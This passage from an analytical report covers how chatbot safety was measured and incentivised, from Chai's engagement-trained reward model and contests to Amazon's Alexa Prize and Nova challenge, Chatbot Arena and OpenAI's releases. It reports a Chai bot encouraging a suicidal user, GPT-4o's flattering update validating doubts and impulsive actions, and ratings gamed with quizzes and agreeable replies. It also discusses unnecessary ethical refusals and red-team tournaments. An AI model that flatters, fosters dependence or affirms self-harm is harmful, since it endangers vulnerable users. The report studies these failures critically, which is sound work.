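Other researchers have found that multi-turn conversation can also worsen performance on ordinary tasks. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that 15 models performed 39 per cent worse on average when instructions were revealed over several turns than when they were given all at once. Models that made a wrong assumption early on did not recover. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame misunderstandings about what the user wants rather than a lack of ability, and report that a method based on this idea reduced the loss.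 *MARS-Bench* (2025) presented the same sports commentary either in one turn or over 20. Most models did worse over 20 turns, but the best, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not.

The user's reaction can matter as much to safety as the number of turns. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. When the teenager objected to an answer, the chatbots failed to keep within limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse 10 to 12 percentage points more often. This happened with more than 80 per cent of the chatbots when no prompt told them that the user might be a teenager. A test that ends after the first good answer would miss these failures.

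It would also miss harm that builds up over many replies. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that says "I'll always be here". The sentence is kind on its own, but may encourage dependence if the bot comforts the same person for months.

Safety does not inevitably decline as conversations get longer. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) found no significant difference in how well a safety system designed for multi-turn conversations worked between conversations of up to 10 turns and those of 11 to 18. The study included too few longer conversations to show whether this holds beyond 18 turns, which is short compared with the two-hour sessions that Microsoft saw in Bing's first week.

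### What staged access bought, and what it missed

Google's restrictions gave the most protection because few people could receive a bad reply, and a conversation about dogs gave LaMDA few chances to produce one. But the restrictions also meant that Google learned almost nothing about how LaMDA responded to users who were lonely or asked about its feelings, since ratings of replies about dogs could not show this. Lemoine had just shown that such conversations could have serious effects.

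OpenAI's open access exposed ChatGPT to a much wider range of people and subjects, but users reported individual replies. When a safeguard weakens over hundreds of messages, no single reply may look worth reporting. OpenAI made its public statement about long conversations almost three years after the launch. Before then, ratings of individual replies had also failed to reveal that an April 2025 update made ChatGPT too flattering.

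The best argument for Microsoft's preview is that it revealed the problem with long chats within about a week. The company wrote in *The new Bing and Edge* that internal testing would not typically find such long sessions. But it could have asked its testers to keep talking. It also had software that played the user in simulated conversations, and could have run some of these for 50 turns with little effort. Finding the fault did not require a million people either, since a handful of reporters had helped to expose it. The preview's most prominent figure, a 71 per cent approval rate, was for Bing's search answers and did not reveal the problem with long chats.

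The cap protected users, but it also kept the public preview from showing whether the revised prompt worked in long sessions. Microsoft had said the trouble began at 15 questions, and no session could reach that length until later in March. Raising the limit in steps was a sensible way to test this. However, Microsoft published no rate of bad replies for any step, so outsiders can't tell whether Bing had improved or people had lost interest in provoking it.

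In 2026, OpenAI started with a smaller trial for a model designed to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company gave some staff monitored access, saw failures that its tests had missed and paused the trial. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and then restored limited access. This let OpenAI correct the model before customers used it. A staff trial would reveal less about a companion chatbot, because it is unlikely to include users such as a 13-year-old who talks to the chatbot every night.

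## Chai's contests: chatbots ranked by users of a companion app

Unlike a staff trial, a companion app already has devoted users. Chai lets people create chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters and share them with other users. According to PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), a company press release, William Beauchamp began building the app with his sister in Cambridge, England, in 2020. Chai Research later moved to Palo Alto, California. In 2023 the company began offering cash prizes to outside developers whose language models did best with the app's users.

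Chai sold premium subscriptions, so it had a commercial reason to keep people coming back. The subscriptions started at around $14 a month, according to the Mozilla Foundation's review of the app.

### Training on engagement

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a method Chai developed before the contest to make its own bots more engaging. Chai started with GPT-J, a free language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels because ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland. Chai then trained a second, smaller model, called the reward model, to predict which replies users would find engaging.

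GauchoChat's builders also trained a reward model on their users' behaviour, but Chai had far more data, with 50 million partial conversations. It tried three kinds of label:

- Continuation: a reply was good if the user sent at least a set number of further messages.
- Retry: a reply was bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one.
- Stars: the app asked users to rate 5 per cent of replies from one to four stars.

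The most successful version in the retention test combined the first two. Its score for a reply was

score = P(the user continues and does not press retry | the conversation so far and this reply).

For each message, GPT-J wrote four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. Suppose a user writes late at night that they can't sleep after an argument with their sister. The replies and numbers below are invented, and the real reward model gives only the final score.

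| Candidate reply | Chance that the user continues | Chance of no retry if they continue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds hard." | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| "What did she say that hurt most?" | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| "Try to sleep, and ring her tomorrow." | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| "I'd never argue with you. Stay and talk to me." | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The app would send the last reply. The advice to sleep scores lowest because a user who follows it stops chatting. None of the three labels records whether the user slept or made up with their sister, so the reward model can't learn to score replies on either outcome.

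### Longer conversations and more returning users

Irvine and colleagues evaluated the method with A/B tests, which give separate groups of users different versions of a product. The first test tracked randomly selected users for 12 hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions, and compared the groups by the average number of messages users sent per session. If a reward model beat the previous best, a second test followed new users for 30 days, with at least 10,000 in each group.

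The table shows the gains over the same chatbot without a reward model, measured in a 30-day test. Retention is the share of new users who were active on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains. If 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30 per cent gain raises that to 13. The retention figures have error margins of about 4.5 points, so the combined label was not clearly better than the retry label alone.

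The bot with the longest single sessions was not the one users returned to most. Avoiding replies that people rejected hardly lengthened conversations but brought many more users back. Conversation length is therefore a poor guide even to what a company wants. Users who return may be satisfied, lonely or both.

Star ratings were less useful than users' behaviour. About 84 per cent of rated replies got the maximum four stars, and reward models trained on the stars lengthened conversations by less than 10 per cent. The abstract's gain of "up to 70%" is hard to reconcile with the results section, where the largest gain is 54 per cent, partly from switching to a different chatbot. The paper is unfinished in places, with "X%" where one result should be.

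### The death of a Belgian user

In late March 2023, La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* reported that a Belgian man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of intense exchanges with a chatbot. The chatbot, Eliza, was on Chai and used GPT-J, though some reports mentioned ChatGPT. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* adds that he had two young children and that the first signs of trouble had appeared about two years earlier, when he became very anxious about the environment.

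The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023) summarises chat logs that La Libre reviewed. The man came to believe that Eliza and artificial intelligence could solve the climate crisis, and suggested sacrificing himself if the bot would look after the planet. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, the bot replied, "We will live together, as one person, in paradise." This reply is an example of the yea-sayer effect, and agreeing with a suicidal user can be deadly.

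His widow told La Libre that without Eliza he would still be alive. She may be right, but the logs can't establish what he would have done without the bot. They show that it encouraged a suicidal man, which was a grave failure whether or not it caused his death.

It is also unclear whether engagement training affected the replies he received. Chai Research dates the general release of its best-of-four reward model to March 2023, but it had tested versions on some users before then, so his bot may or may not have used one.

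The app also described methods of suicide with very little prompting when Motherboard, Vice's technology site, tried it. Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, called the death "a grave precedent", according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*.

*Grieving Widow Blames AI Chatbot for Husband's Suicide* quotes Beauchamp's response that Chai would now show "a helpful text" beneath any unsafe discussion, as Instagram and Twitter did. Such a text might lead someone to a crisis line, but it leaves the bot's reply unchanged. If the bot is urging the user towards suicide, the user sees two conflicting messages and may trust the one from the companion they have talked to for weeks.

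### Does moderation drive users away?

Chai's researchers argued that a chatbot could be both safe and enjoyable. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, April 2023) reported an experiment that divided new users among five versions of the chatbot. A toxicity classifier scored the safety of 10,000 replies from each version.

| Version | Average safety score | 30-day retention compared with the original |
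|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on novels | 50.5% | – |
| Further trained on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| The same, then trained on users' safe edits to replies | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| The same, but trained on all users' edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| Trained on all edits, with a moderation layer | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for Chai's position. They cover the same model with and without moderation, and the moderated version kept about 5 per cent more users, so a filter that blocks unsafe messages doesn't necessarily drive users away.

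Of the two versions trained on users' edits, however, the one trained without the unsafe edits was much safer but kept about 5 per cent fewer users than the one trained on all of them. A company that chose only by retention would have picked the moderated version over the safest one. The paper gives no group sizes or error margins, so either difference could be smaller than it looks.

"Safe" had a narrow meaning here. Chai removed training examples that it categorized as hate, sexual content or violence, but it had no category for self-harm, so the experiment gives no evidence about how making a bot safer for suicidal users would affect retention.

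### What the safety framework measured

Two months later, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) set out the company's principles in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*. It has three parts:

- Content safeguarding, which means keeping harmful characters, replies and pictures off the app.
- Stability and robustness, meaning that the bots should cope with new kinds of users and with attempts to manipulate them.
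- Operational transparency and traceability, which requires records that let the company investigate a fault.

Some of Chai's methods were sensible. Before a new character became public, software fed it thousands of logged conversations and ran a safety classifier on its answers. If the classifier found too many problems, Chai discarded the character. This tested what the character said, which its name and description might not reveal. Chai also logged every conversation, so staff could read the exchange behind a complaint.

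The framework's measure of success was much cruder. Chai counted words from a list covering hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence:

unsafe share = listed words in a day's conversations / all words in those conversations.

Chai reported that the share of listed words fell after updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and concluded that its model was safe to deploy. The measure can't support that conclusion. A bot's message "We will live together, as one person, in paradise" would probably add nothing to the count, while the question "Are you thinking about suicide?" could increase it. The count also includes users' words, so it can fall because users change the subject. Chai reports that a typical day has 2 million conversations averaging 500 words, so even one listed word in a million would mean 1,000 a day.

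The framework came out about three months after the press reported the Belgian man's death. It does not describe the helpful text that Beauchamp had promised, or any other way of responding to a suicidal user.

### The contest and its ranking

Chai opened its contest to outside developers in the summer of 2023. Chai Research's *Chai Prize* (2023), a press release of 15 August, announced a $1 million competition "evaluated by real user engagement". The company had already paid out $20,000 within a month of the launch, so the contest seems to have started around mid-July.

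Chai Research's *Chai Guanaco*, the guide to the first version, explains how it worked:

1. A developer joined the contest's Discord server, introduced themselves and asked for a key.
2. They submitted a language model based on GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters.
3. Chai converted the model to run quickly, which typically took about ten minutes, and put it through a "safety + integrity checker".
4. If the model passed, the app served it to users, who could rate it in "arena mode".
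5. A public leaderboard ranked the models, and cash prizes depended on their positions.

The guide gives the share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an example of a ranking measure. It also puts the app's audience at more than 500,000 people a day, although Irvine and colleagues had written of "millions of daily users" a few months earlier. The contest was later renamed Chaiverse. It advertised 1.4 million daily users and also accepted reward models and blends of several chatbots, according to Chai Research's *Chaiverse*.

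Developers could download users' feedback on their models and the conversations themselves. This helped them find faults, but it also let outsiders read what people had told a companion chatbot. Chai Research's contest rules required participants to keep the data secure and use it only for non-commercial purposes, but a Discord introduction is a weak check on who receives it.

The ranking measure changed over time, and users' votes did not always decide the order. Under the rules, Chai published the current measure on Discord and could change it mid-season if most participants agreed. Release notes collected by Safety CLI describe one ranking that combined thumbs-up votes with "model eval" scores, and another that left out the votes until a second phase. Prizes still depended on leaderboard position in February 2024, according to Dataconomy's *What is Chaiverse* (2024).

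Under the published rules, a model had to pass the safety checker to enter, but the rules describe no extra points for passing by a wide margin. If two models passed, and the more cautious one got 65 per cent approval while the other got 70, the less cautious one would win on votes alone. The company could disqualify people for "metric hacking", but a developer who made a bot more flattering would have been trying to please its users, which was the aim of the contest.

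An entry test can work well if it is demanding. Amazon also certified bots before letting customers rate them, but it selected a few university teams and worked with them for months. Chai invited developers from most of the world, and the guide gives no pass mark or error rate for Chai's checker, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the test was.

Chai Research later played down prize money, writing that it had "tried paying developers" but that feedback, recognition and the satisfaction of building a popular model were stronger motives.

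### Chai since the contest

Chai also kept training its own models for engagement. In May 2023, about two months after the Belgian man's death became public, it introduced a model trained to make chat sessions less likely to end. It reports further engagement gains of 20 per cent from a new training method in March 2024 and 15 per cent from another in March 2025.

In April 2025, Senator Padilla's office (2025) published a letter asking Beauchamp how Chai protected the mental health of minors. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, then demanded answers covering July to September 2025. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* report that Chai had the equivalent of 6.5 people working on safety and took no action against users it found to be underage. In a 2026 survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 1 per cent had used the app, which would be about 25,000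 children nationally.

eSafety also found that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. Chai's account was different. It said that a separate model took over when a classifier detected an intention to self-harm, and that this model provided "resources and de-escalation". The regulator published both statements without explaining the conflict.

Chai rejected sentiment analysis, which looks for signs of distress in the user's words, as "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling" and classified the user's intention instead. The objection is reasonable, because a person can enjoy writing about a miserable character. But real danger can also resemble fiction. A man who offers to sacrifice himself so that a machine will save the planet might easily be mistaken for someone writing a story.

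By 2025, Chai also considered safety when training its models. It told eSafety that it used a "Family Friendly Score" to penalise toxic replies, and a reward model to prevent harmful ones on all the models it hosted itself. It described its tools' error rates only as high, medium or low, so readers cannot tell how often they failed. Chai was also introducing a system to refuse and redirect messages about self-harm and child sexual abuse.

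Chai ended free access in Australia on 8 March 2026. On 12 July it announced that Apple was reviewing a new version of the app, which Beauchamp considered the safest yet. According to PR Newswire, the company had about 15 staff and more than $100 million in annual revenue, and the new version had an "entirely new AI governance system" with more human oversight. Chai gave no test results for the system. It said the whole team had worked from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on a Saturday to release it as fast as possible.

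## Did competition help or hinder learning about safety?

Outside developers had to pass a safety check to enter Chai's contest, but they won prizes for pleasing users. Amazon's Alexa Prize worked in much the same way. Teams had to filter offensive content before their bots could reach the public, and then competed mainly on ratings.

### What Amazon rewarded and what it only required

Under Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* for 2022–23, every selected university received a $250,000 research grant as long as its team stayed in the contest. The grant was meant to support two full-time students, so a team did not have to win a prize to pay for its work.

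Applicants answered ten questions. One asked how they would create an experience that users found engaging, and another asked about risks as part of the technical plan. None asked how they would protect users from harm. Amazon chose teams for their scientific contribution, technical merit, novelty and ability to carry out their plans. The selected teams then went through these stages:

1. **Staff trial.** Amazon first certified each bot and let employees try it. It could then require a minimum average rating, reliable service and an ability to filter offensive content before opening the bot to the public.
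2. **Public trial.** Customers talked to the bots and rated them. Amazon could set the same three conditions for entry to the semi-finals.
3. **Semi-finals.** The two bots with the highest average ratings over the last 14 days went through to the final. If two bots tied, the one with longer conversations won. Amazon could add up to three more for their relevance, coherence, interest, speed and scientific merit.
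4. **Final.** Judges scored conversations from 1 to 5 on similar qualities, and again the length of the conversations settled ties.
5. **Grand prize.** The winner's university received $1 million if the bot scored at least 4.0 and at least two-thirds of its conversations in the final lasted 20 minutes.

An article about the 2023 result described the two-thirds condition as a test of pace and coherence, but the rules define it by length.

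A team gained nothing directly by filtering much better than Amazon's minimum, but it risked disqualification if it filtered worse. Amazon could disqualify any bot it judged to have caused harm. If a bot gave offensive replies, Amazon could also suspend it temporarily or ignore the ratings of those conversations.

Ignoring the customer's rating is an odd penalty for an offensive reply. A customer who has just heard one may well give a single star, and removing that rating would raise the bot's average. The same sentence of the rules also applies the penalty to strings of jokes and quiz questions, where it makes more sense because a team might use them to inflate its ratings.

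Amazon's rules described rating manipulation in much more detail than harm. They banned paying for ratings, exchanging them, offering inducements for them and generating them with software, and they allowed Amazon to discard scores from people who used several accounts. They contained no comparable list of harms and set no pass mark for the filter.

### How ratings affected traffic, and who got the other places

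Ram and colleagues explain that the extra traffic highly rated bots received in 2017 depended on their average ratings over various periods. Under a strictly proportional rule, a bot averaging 4 would get twice as many users as one averaging 2. Amazon adjusted the weights to give customers a better experience while leaving every team enough traffic to learn from.

Sending more users to the higher-rated bots gave their builders more data for improving them. But if one of those bots had a rare and serious fault, the fault would harm more people.

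Amazon itself chose the teams for wildcard places, which reduced the effect of public ratings. In 2017, more than a thousand employees rated the bots for the single wildcard place, and senior scientists reviewed the teams' papers. The employees ranked the bots almost as the public did, with a correlation of 0.93, so their ratings probably changed little on their own.

Wildcards affected the results. Amazon's *Alexa, Tell Me More* reports that the two highest-rated bots of 2018 came from Prague and Heriot-Watt, and that Amazon picked a University of California team as the third finalist. That team won, according to Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize Winner Is the University of California Davis* (2018).

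Amazon's announced criteria for two wildcard places in 2020 included the "appropriateness and accuracy of responses", along with ratings, range of topics and scientific merit. The places went to Stanford and Santa Cruz, and Stanford came second in the final. Amazon did not publish how much appropriateness counted, so it is unclear whether a careful bot with mediocre ratings could have won a wildcard place. The 2022–23 rules no longer listed appropriateness among the wildcard criteria.

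The 2023 science prize was a bigger change. Emory's students shared $500,000 for winning in 2020, but in 2023 Amazon split that sum equally between the best conversations and the best science. Scientists graded presentations from 1 to 10 for the science prize, and teams could compete for it without reaching the final.

Amazon Science said the new category would let teams study the fundamentals of open dialogue more deeply. The category did not reward safety specifically, but Stanford won it with a bot whose prepared replies people could read and correct in advance. A team could now spend months on that kind of work even if customers never noticed the difference.

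### Why an average rating misses rare harm

A score from 1 to 5 is a good measure of whether people enjoy a conversation, and it also reflects some of a bot's mistakes. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) compared the 2017 bots and found a correlation of −0.88 between a bot's average rating and its share of incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate replies. A team that tried to raise its ratings therefore had a reason to reduce such replies overall.

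Serious harm is different because it is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a reply as bad as the one about foster parents, and the user then gives one star instead of five. The bot's average rating falls by 0.0004 stars.

Venkatesh and colleagues report that individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 stars. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d stars between two bots at the usual level of significance, each bot would need roughly

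ratings = 16 × (1.5 / d)².

In this example, detecting a difference of 0.1 stars would take 3,600 ratings, which a popular bot could collect. Detecting the 0.0004-star gain from eliminating every seriously offensive reply would take 225 million, and the whole 2017 contest produced only hundreds of thousands. A new feature that raised the average by 0.1 stars would also improve a team's position 250 times as much as eliminating those replies.

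This is an argument for making safety an entry requirement. A bot that tells a child to hurt somebody should not be able to make up for it by talking very well about films, and the threat of disqualification can prevent that trade-off. But a requirement works only if the organiser can tell when a bot has broken it. Amazon's monitor looked mainly for offensive language, so a team was unlikely to be disqualified for a calm, polite reply that ignored a user in danger.

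Venkatesh and colleagues at Amazon compared bots by combining ten measures, including ratings from frequent users, median conversation length and variety of topics. A bot earned a point for each measure on which it came within the margin of error of the two top-rated bots. None of the ten measured safety separately, and one of them, the response error rate, counted a dangerous reply the same as an irrelevant one.

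The user feedback form had a similar gap. Johnston and colleagues describe a touch-screen menu that Amazon introduced after the 2023 semi-finals. Users who gave a low rating could ask for a deeper conversation, faster responses, more interesting topics, better visuals or better understanding. The menu had no option for reporting that the bot had been offensive or had frightened them, although Meta and Google had both included an option for offensive replies in 2022.

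The menu raised the share of conversations over 30 seconds that received a rating from 45 to 55 per cent. People could still comment by voice, but those who tapped an answer had no direct way to report harm, so Amazon learned no more about safety from the added feedback.

### The quizzes of 2017

Teams quickly learned what raised their scores. Khatri and colleagues show that the average number of turns per conversation jumped twice in 2017, at the end of the semi-finals and in the last week of September. Both times, teams had added games and quizzes to get higher ratings and longer conversations. Amazon told teams to remove the games and quizzes each time, and banned the technique in 2018.

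A quiz is an easy way to lengthen a conversation because each answer leads to another question and the bot needs to understand little of what the user says. Bots with longer conversations also tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.81 between average rating and median duration, so teams could reasonably expect quizzes to increase both.

The quizzes were harmless, and some customers presumably enjoyed them, but they show how directly teams responded to the score. The problem also returned quickly, with a second jump in turns about six weeks after the first. Amazon could correct it because a sudden rise in turns is obvious on a graph. If a team had raised its ratings by agreeing with everything users said, there would have been no such obvious sign.

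Ram and colleagues found that work on the user experience took the least effort and produced the largest gains in ratings, while teams that concentrated on science at the expense of user experience were not among the top performers. Students with a week to spare before the semi-finals therefore had good reason to improve the bot's small talk instead of studying how it answered people in distress.

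The pressure was still there six years later. Johnston and colleagues describe how the 2023 finalists spent part of the contest working on their bots' underlying design, which shifted attention away from "chasing user satisfaction". The teams turned back to ratings to win a place in the final as the last 14 days of the semi-finals approached, which were the days that counted under the rules.

### What the teams learned because they had taken part

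But the contest gave researchers conversations with real customers, which they could hardly have got elsewhere. *Gunrock 2.0* (Liang, Chau and colleagues, 2020) points out that companies keep customers' conversations private, for good reasons, and that academics usually have to pay people to play roles. Alexa customers had their own reasons for talking. Someone paid to act angry may not respond to a change of subject as a really angry person would.

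The competitions helped safety research most clearly by letting teams run live experiments. Stanford compared replies to abuse using more than 13,000 conversations in which people had offended the bot unprompted. A laboratory could not easily have recruited those people, and asking volunteers to insult a bot would have changed the behaviour under study.

Amazon also made such experiments easier. Its CoBot toolkit could give different groups of users different versions of a bot and match their ratings to the conversations. Khatri and colleagues estimate that in 2018 a new team needed weeks to build a basic socialbot with the toolkit, compared with months the year before. By 2023, Amazon had cut the time needed to deploy a change from 20 minutes to under five, so students could also remove a faulty reply sooner.

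Shared tools spread safety measures to teams that might not have built their own. Gunrock 2.0, for instance, combined Amazon's classifier for offensive speech with the team's own list. When either detected profanity, the bot told the user that the topic was inappropriate and suggested another. But a mistake in a shared classifier can affect many bots at once. Viola's team replaced Amazon's classifier because of its false alarms.

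People helped one another despite the competition. Students contributed code to CoBot, and the Prague team let Amazon give rival teams a display that highlighted words as Alexa spoke them. Amazon studied the 2017 bots for successful strategies and common pitfalls before designing the next year's toolkit.

Safety and ratings also sometimes improved together. Madrid's module for sensitive opinions was associated with higher ratings, although the comparison may have overstated its benefit. If users dislike curt refusals, a team seeking higher ratings has a reason to write better refusals.

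It is harder to show that the prize itself produced these benefits. The ranking probably brought more publicity, and so more users, and it gave students a deadline. But the experiments on abuse depended on access to customers, and Amazon could have given the same universities that access, along with its tools and analysts, without ranking them. A research programme with no winner could also have let teams test replies that might annoy people. Stanford avoided testing such replies because it had to keep customers satisfied.

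### What the public could find out

The 2022–23 rules required every team to submit a technical article detailed enough for other researchers to repeat the work, and to include the results of any comparisons it had run. Amazon committed to publishing these articles. Amazon Science's *Alexa Prize Proceedings* list 93 items. Stanford also released its bot's code and, according to Stanford NLP, had four more papers accepted at academic conferences in 2021.

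The competitions left a better record than companies usually do when they test a product, because even a team that came last had to explain what it had built. Reports of failures could help others, as DREAM's blunt report on its generative models did.

Teams could show the conversations only to their own members and faculty adviser, could not include them in the articles, and had to return or destroy them if Amazon asked. They also had to send Amazon any additional paper at least two weeks before submitting it and make any changes the company requested to protect confidential or sensitive information.

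There was a good case for keeping the conversations secret. People had spoken to these bots in their homes, often without thinking of themselves as research subjects, and some were children. Meta published conversations from BlenderBot 3, but it had told its adult users in advance and let them opt out.

Keeping the conversations secret still made it harder to learn about safety. Other researchers could not check how Stanford's software had recognised offence, or apply a better detector to the same conversations. Heriot-Watt's researchers could not quote the insults they had found. A team that found a dangerous exchange could not show the log to a rival whose bot might have the same fault.

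The rules allowed teams to publish totals, as Stanford and Heriot-Watt did in their studies of abuse. Amazon could also have published the number of takedowns, the reasons for them and how long each repair took, without revealing anything customers had said.

It published none of those figures, and the public learned of the worst known incidents from Reuters. Research papers did report some smaller failures, such as the remarks about Santa Claus.

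Competition did not make the secrecy inevitable. Airlines compete for passengers, yet aviation authorities publish accident reports. Amazon had a reputation to protect with or without a contest, and a company that held none could have kept the same incidents private. Still, the prize gave teams no reason to volunteer embarrassing cases, because neither judges nor customers scored teams on candour.

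On the available evidence, the contests taught researchers most about frequent problems. Abuse was so common that even teams focused on winning had to deal with it and could measure the results. Emergencies were too rare to affect rankings, and the published reports contain very little about them.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

Companies can create similar incentives without a prize. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

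In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often marks a real fault, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

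Alana's ranker and Chai's reward model learned mainly from users' reactions. OpenAI used ratings as only one of several influences, and the result still went wrong. The ratings may not have been the only cause, since OpenAI wrote that the changes acted together and published no experiment that separated their effects.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy, so the testers had only their impression to counter the apparently good results. The company relied on those results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

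Testing with more users would not have solved the problem, because a larger trial measures approval more precisely without showing whether people approve of the right things. A man who wants to hear that his family is plotting against him may give a thumbs-up to the reply that harms him most. OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking future releases, even when other tests looked good. This policy resembles Amazon's entry requirement, except that OpenAI now knew of a specific fault to look for.

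### Public rankings of chatbots

Chatbot Arena brought chatbot rankings to a far larger audience than the Alexa Prize did. A visitor enters a request, reads two anonymous replies and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Companies advertise a high position, so the ranking can influence which version they release.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticised Chatbot Arena for letting a few large companies test many private versions of their models and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

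Choosing the highest of many scores overstates a model's quality, even if all the models are equally good. If 27 identical versions receive scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be, on average, about 20 points above their true level. The company's versions will differ in quality, so it may also find a better model this way. A rival that submits only one model gets neither advantage.

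The site's operators disputed parts of the study and argued that testing before release helped companies find the models people preferred. That is a fair defence if the aim is to measure preference, but it doesn't show that preference measures safety.

Direct evidence shows that competition and safety can conflict. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Replies that refused a request on ethical grounds won significantly less often than ordinary replies, and less often than refusals that cited a technical limitation. Voters were more forgiving when the request was highly sensitive or the model explained its refusal in detail.

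Some of those refusals were probably unnecessary, and voters were right to mark them down. But votes don't distinguish refusing to discuss a crime novel from refusing to help with a crime, so a company that trained only to win votes would have a reason to remove both refusals. It would also have a reason to explain the remaining ones better, which is the more useful lesson from Pasch's results.

### A contest that counts safety in the score

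Amazon took a different approach in its next series for universities, the Nova AI Challenge, which focused on software development rather than social conversation and held its first final in June 2025. Sahai, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge – Trusted AI*, describe how five teams built coding assistants and five others built automated opponents to test them in a series of tournaments.

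An assistant scored higher the more often it avoided giving unsafe help or insecure code, but Amazon also tested it on ordinary tasks and lowered its score if it had become less useful. The opposing teams earned credit for both success and variety, so they could not rely on one trick that worked.

An invented example shows why the penalty matters. Multiplying the two results is a simplification, not Amazon's exact formula.

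| Assistant | Share of tests it handled safely | Share of usefulness it kept | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses almost everything | 99% | 20% | 20 |
| Cautious | 95% | 60% | 57 |
| Balanced | 85% | 95% | 81 |
| Helps with almost everything | 30% | 100% | 30 |

The first assistant would win if only safety counted. A small version of BlenderBot became almost perfectly safe in a similar way, by asking to change the subject even in harmless conversations. The last assistant would win if only usefulness counted, provided every assistant passed a lenient entry test. The combined score favours a team that improves the weaker of its two results.

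Such a scheme gives students a reason to keep working on safety after they have met the minimum. Their opponents also look for new faults throughout the contest, whereas Alexa customers found faults by accident. The Czech Technical University, home of Alquist, came second among the teams that built assistants, so experience in the older contest did not prevent a team from doing well in the new one.

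The method has limits as a model for socialbots. It is often easier to tell whether a program contains a known security flaw than whether a reply has helped a lonely person. The opponents were also software built to provoke failures, and they may not behave like a frightened teenager. A combined score can also hide a dangerous weakness. The balanced assistant in the example wins although it fails 15 per cent of the safety tests, and those failures could include the most serious cases.

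It would therefore make sense for a socialbot contest to keep an absolute requirement for the gravest harms and score everything else. Trained people could grade each bot's responses in a random sample of conversations and in tests on subjects such as suicide and chest pain. Amazon's analysts were already labelling replies, so Amazon would mainly have had to change the questions it asked them.

The table compares the main cases by what the organisers rewarded, what they only required, and what they let the public see.

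| Case | Rewarded | Only required | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa Prize, 2017–2021 | User ratings and judges' scores; length for the $1 million grant; appropriateness among the wildcard criteria in 2020 | Certification and no offensive replies | Team papers and overall results, but no conversations or count of takedowns |
| Alexa Prize, 2022–2023 | The same, without appropriateness among the wildcard criteria; scientific innovation through a separate prize | Certification, a minimum ability to filter offensive content, and no harm | Team papers and overall results, again without conversations or takedowns |
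| BlenderBot 3 | No prize; users' feedback went into training | Users' agreement to the terms, and content filters | More than 353,000 conversations and estimated rates of inappropriate replies |
| Chai's contests | Position on a leaderboard, based largely on users' votes | Passing a safety checker | Rankings, but no pass mark or error rate for the checker |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Several training signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Passing tests before release, none of them specifically for sycophancy | OpenAI's account of the failure, but not the ratings |
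| Nova AI Challenge, 2025 | Safety combined with usefulness; for opposing teams, success and variety | Working with the coding model that Amazon supplied | Team papers and Amazon's overview |
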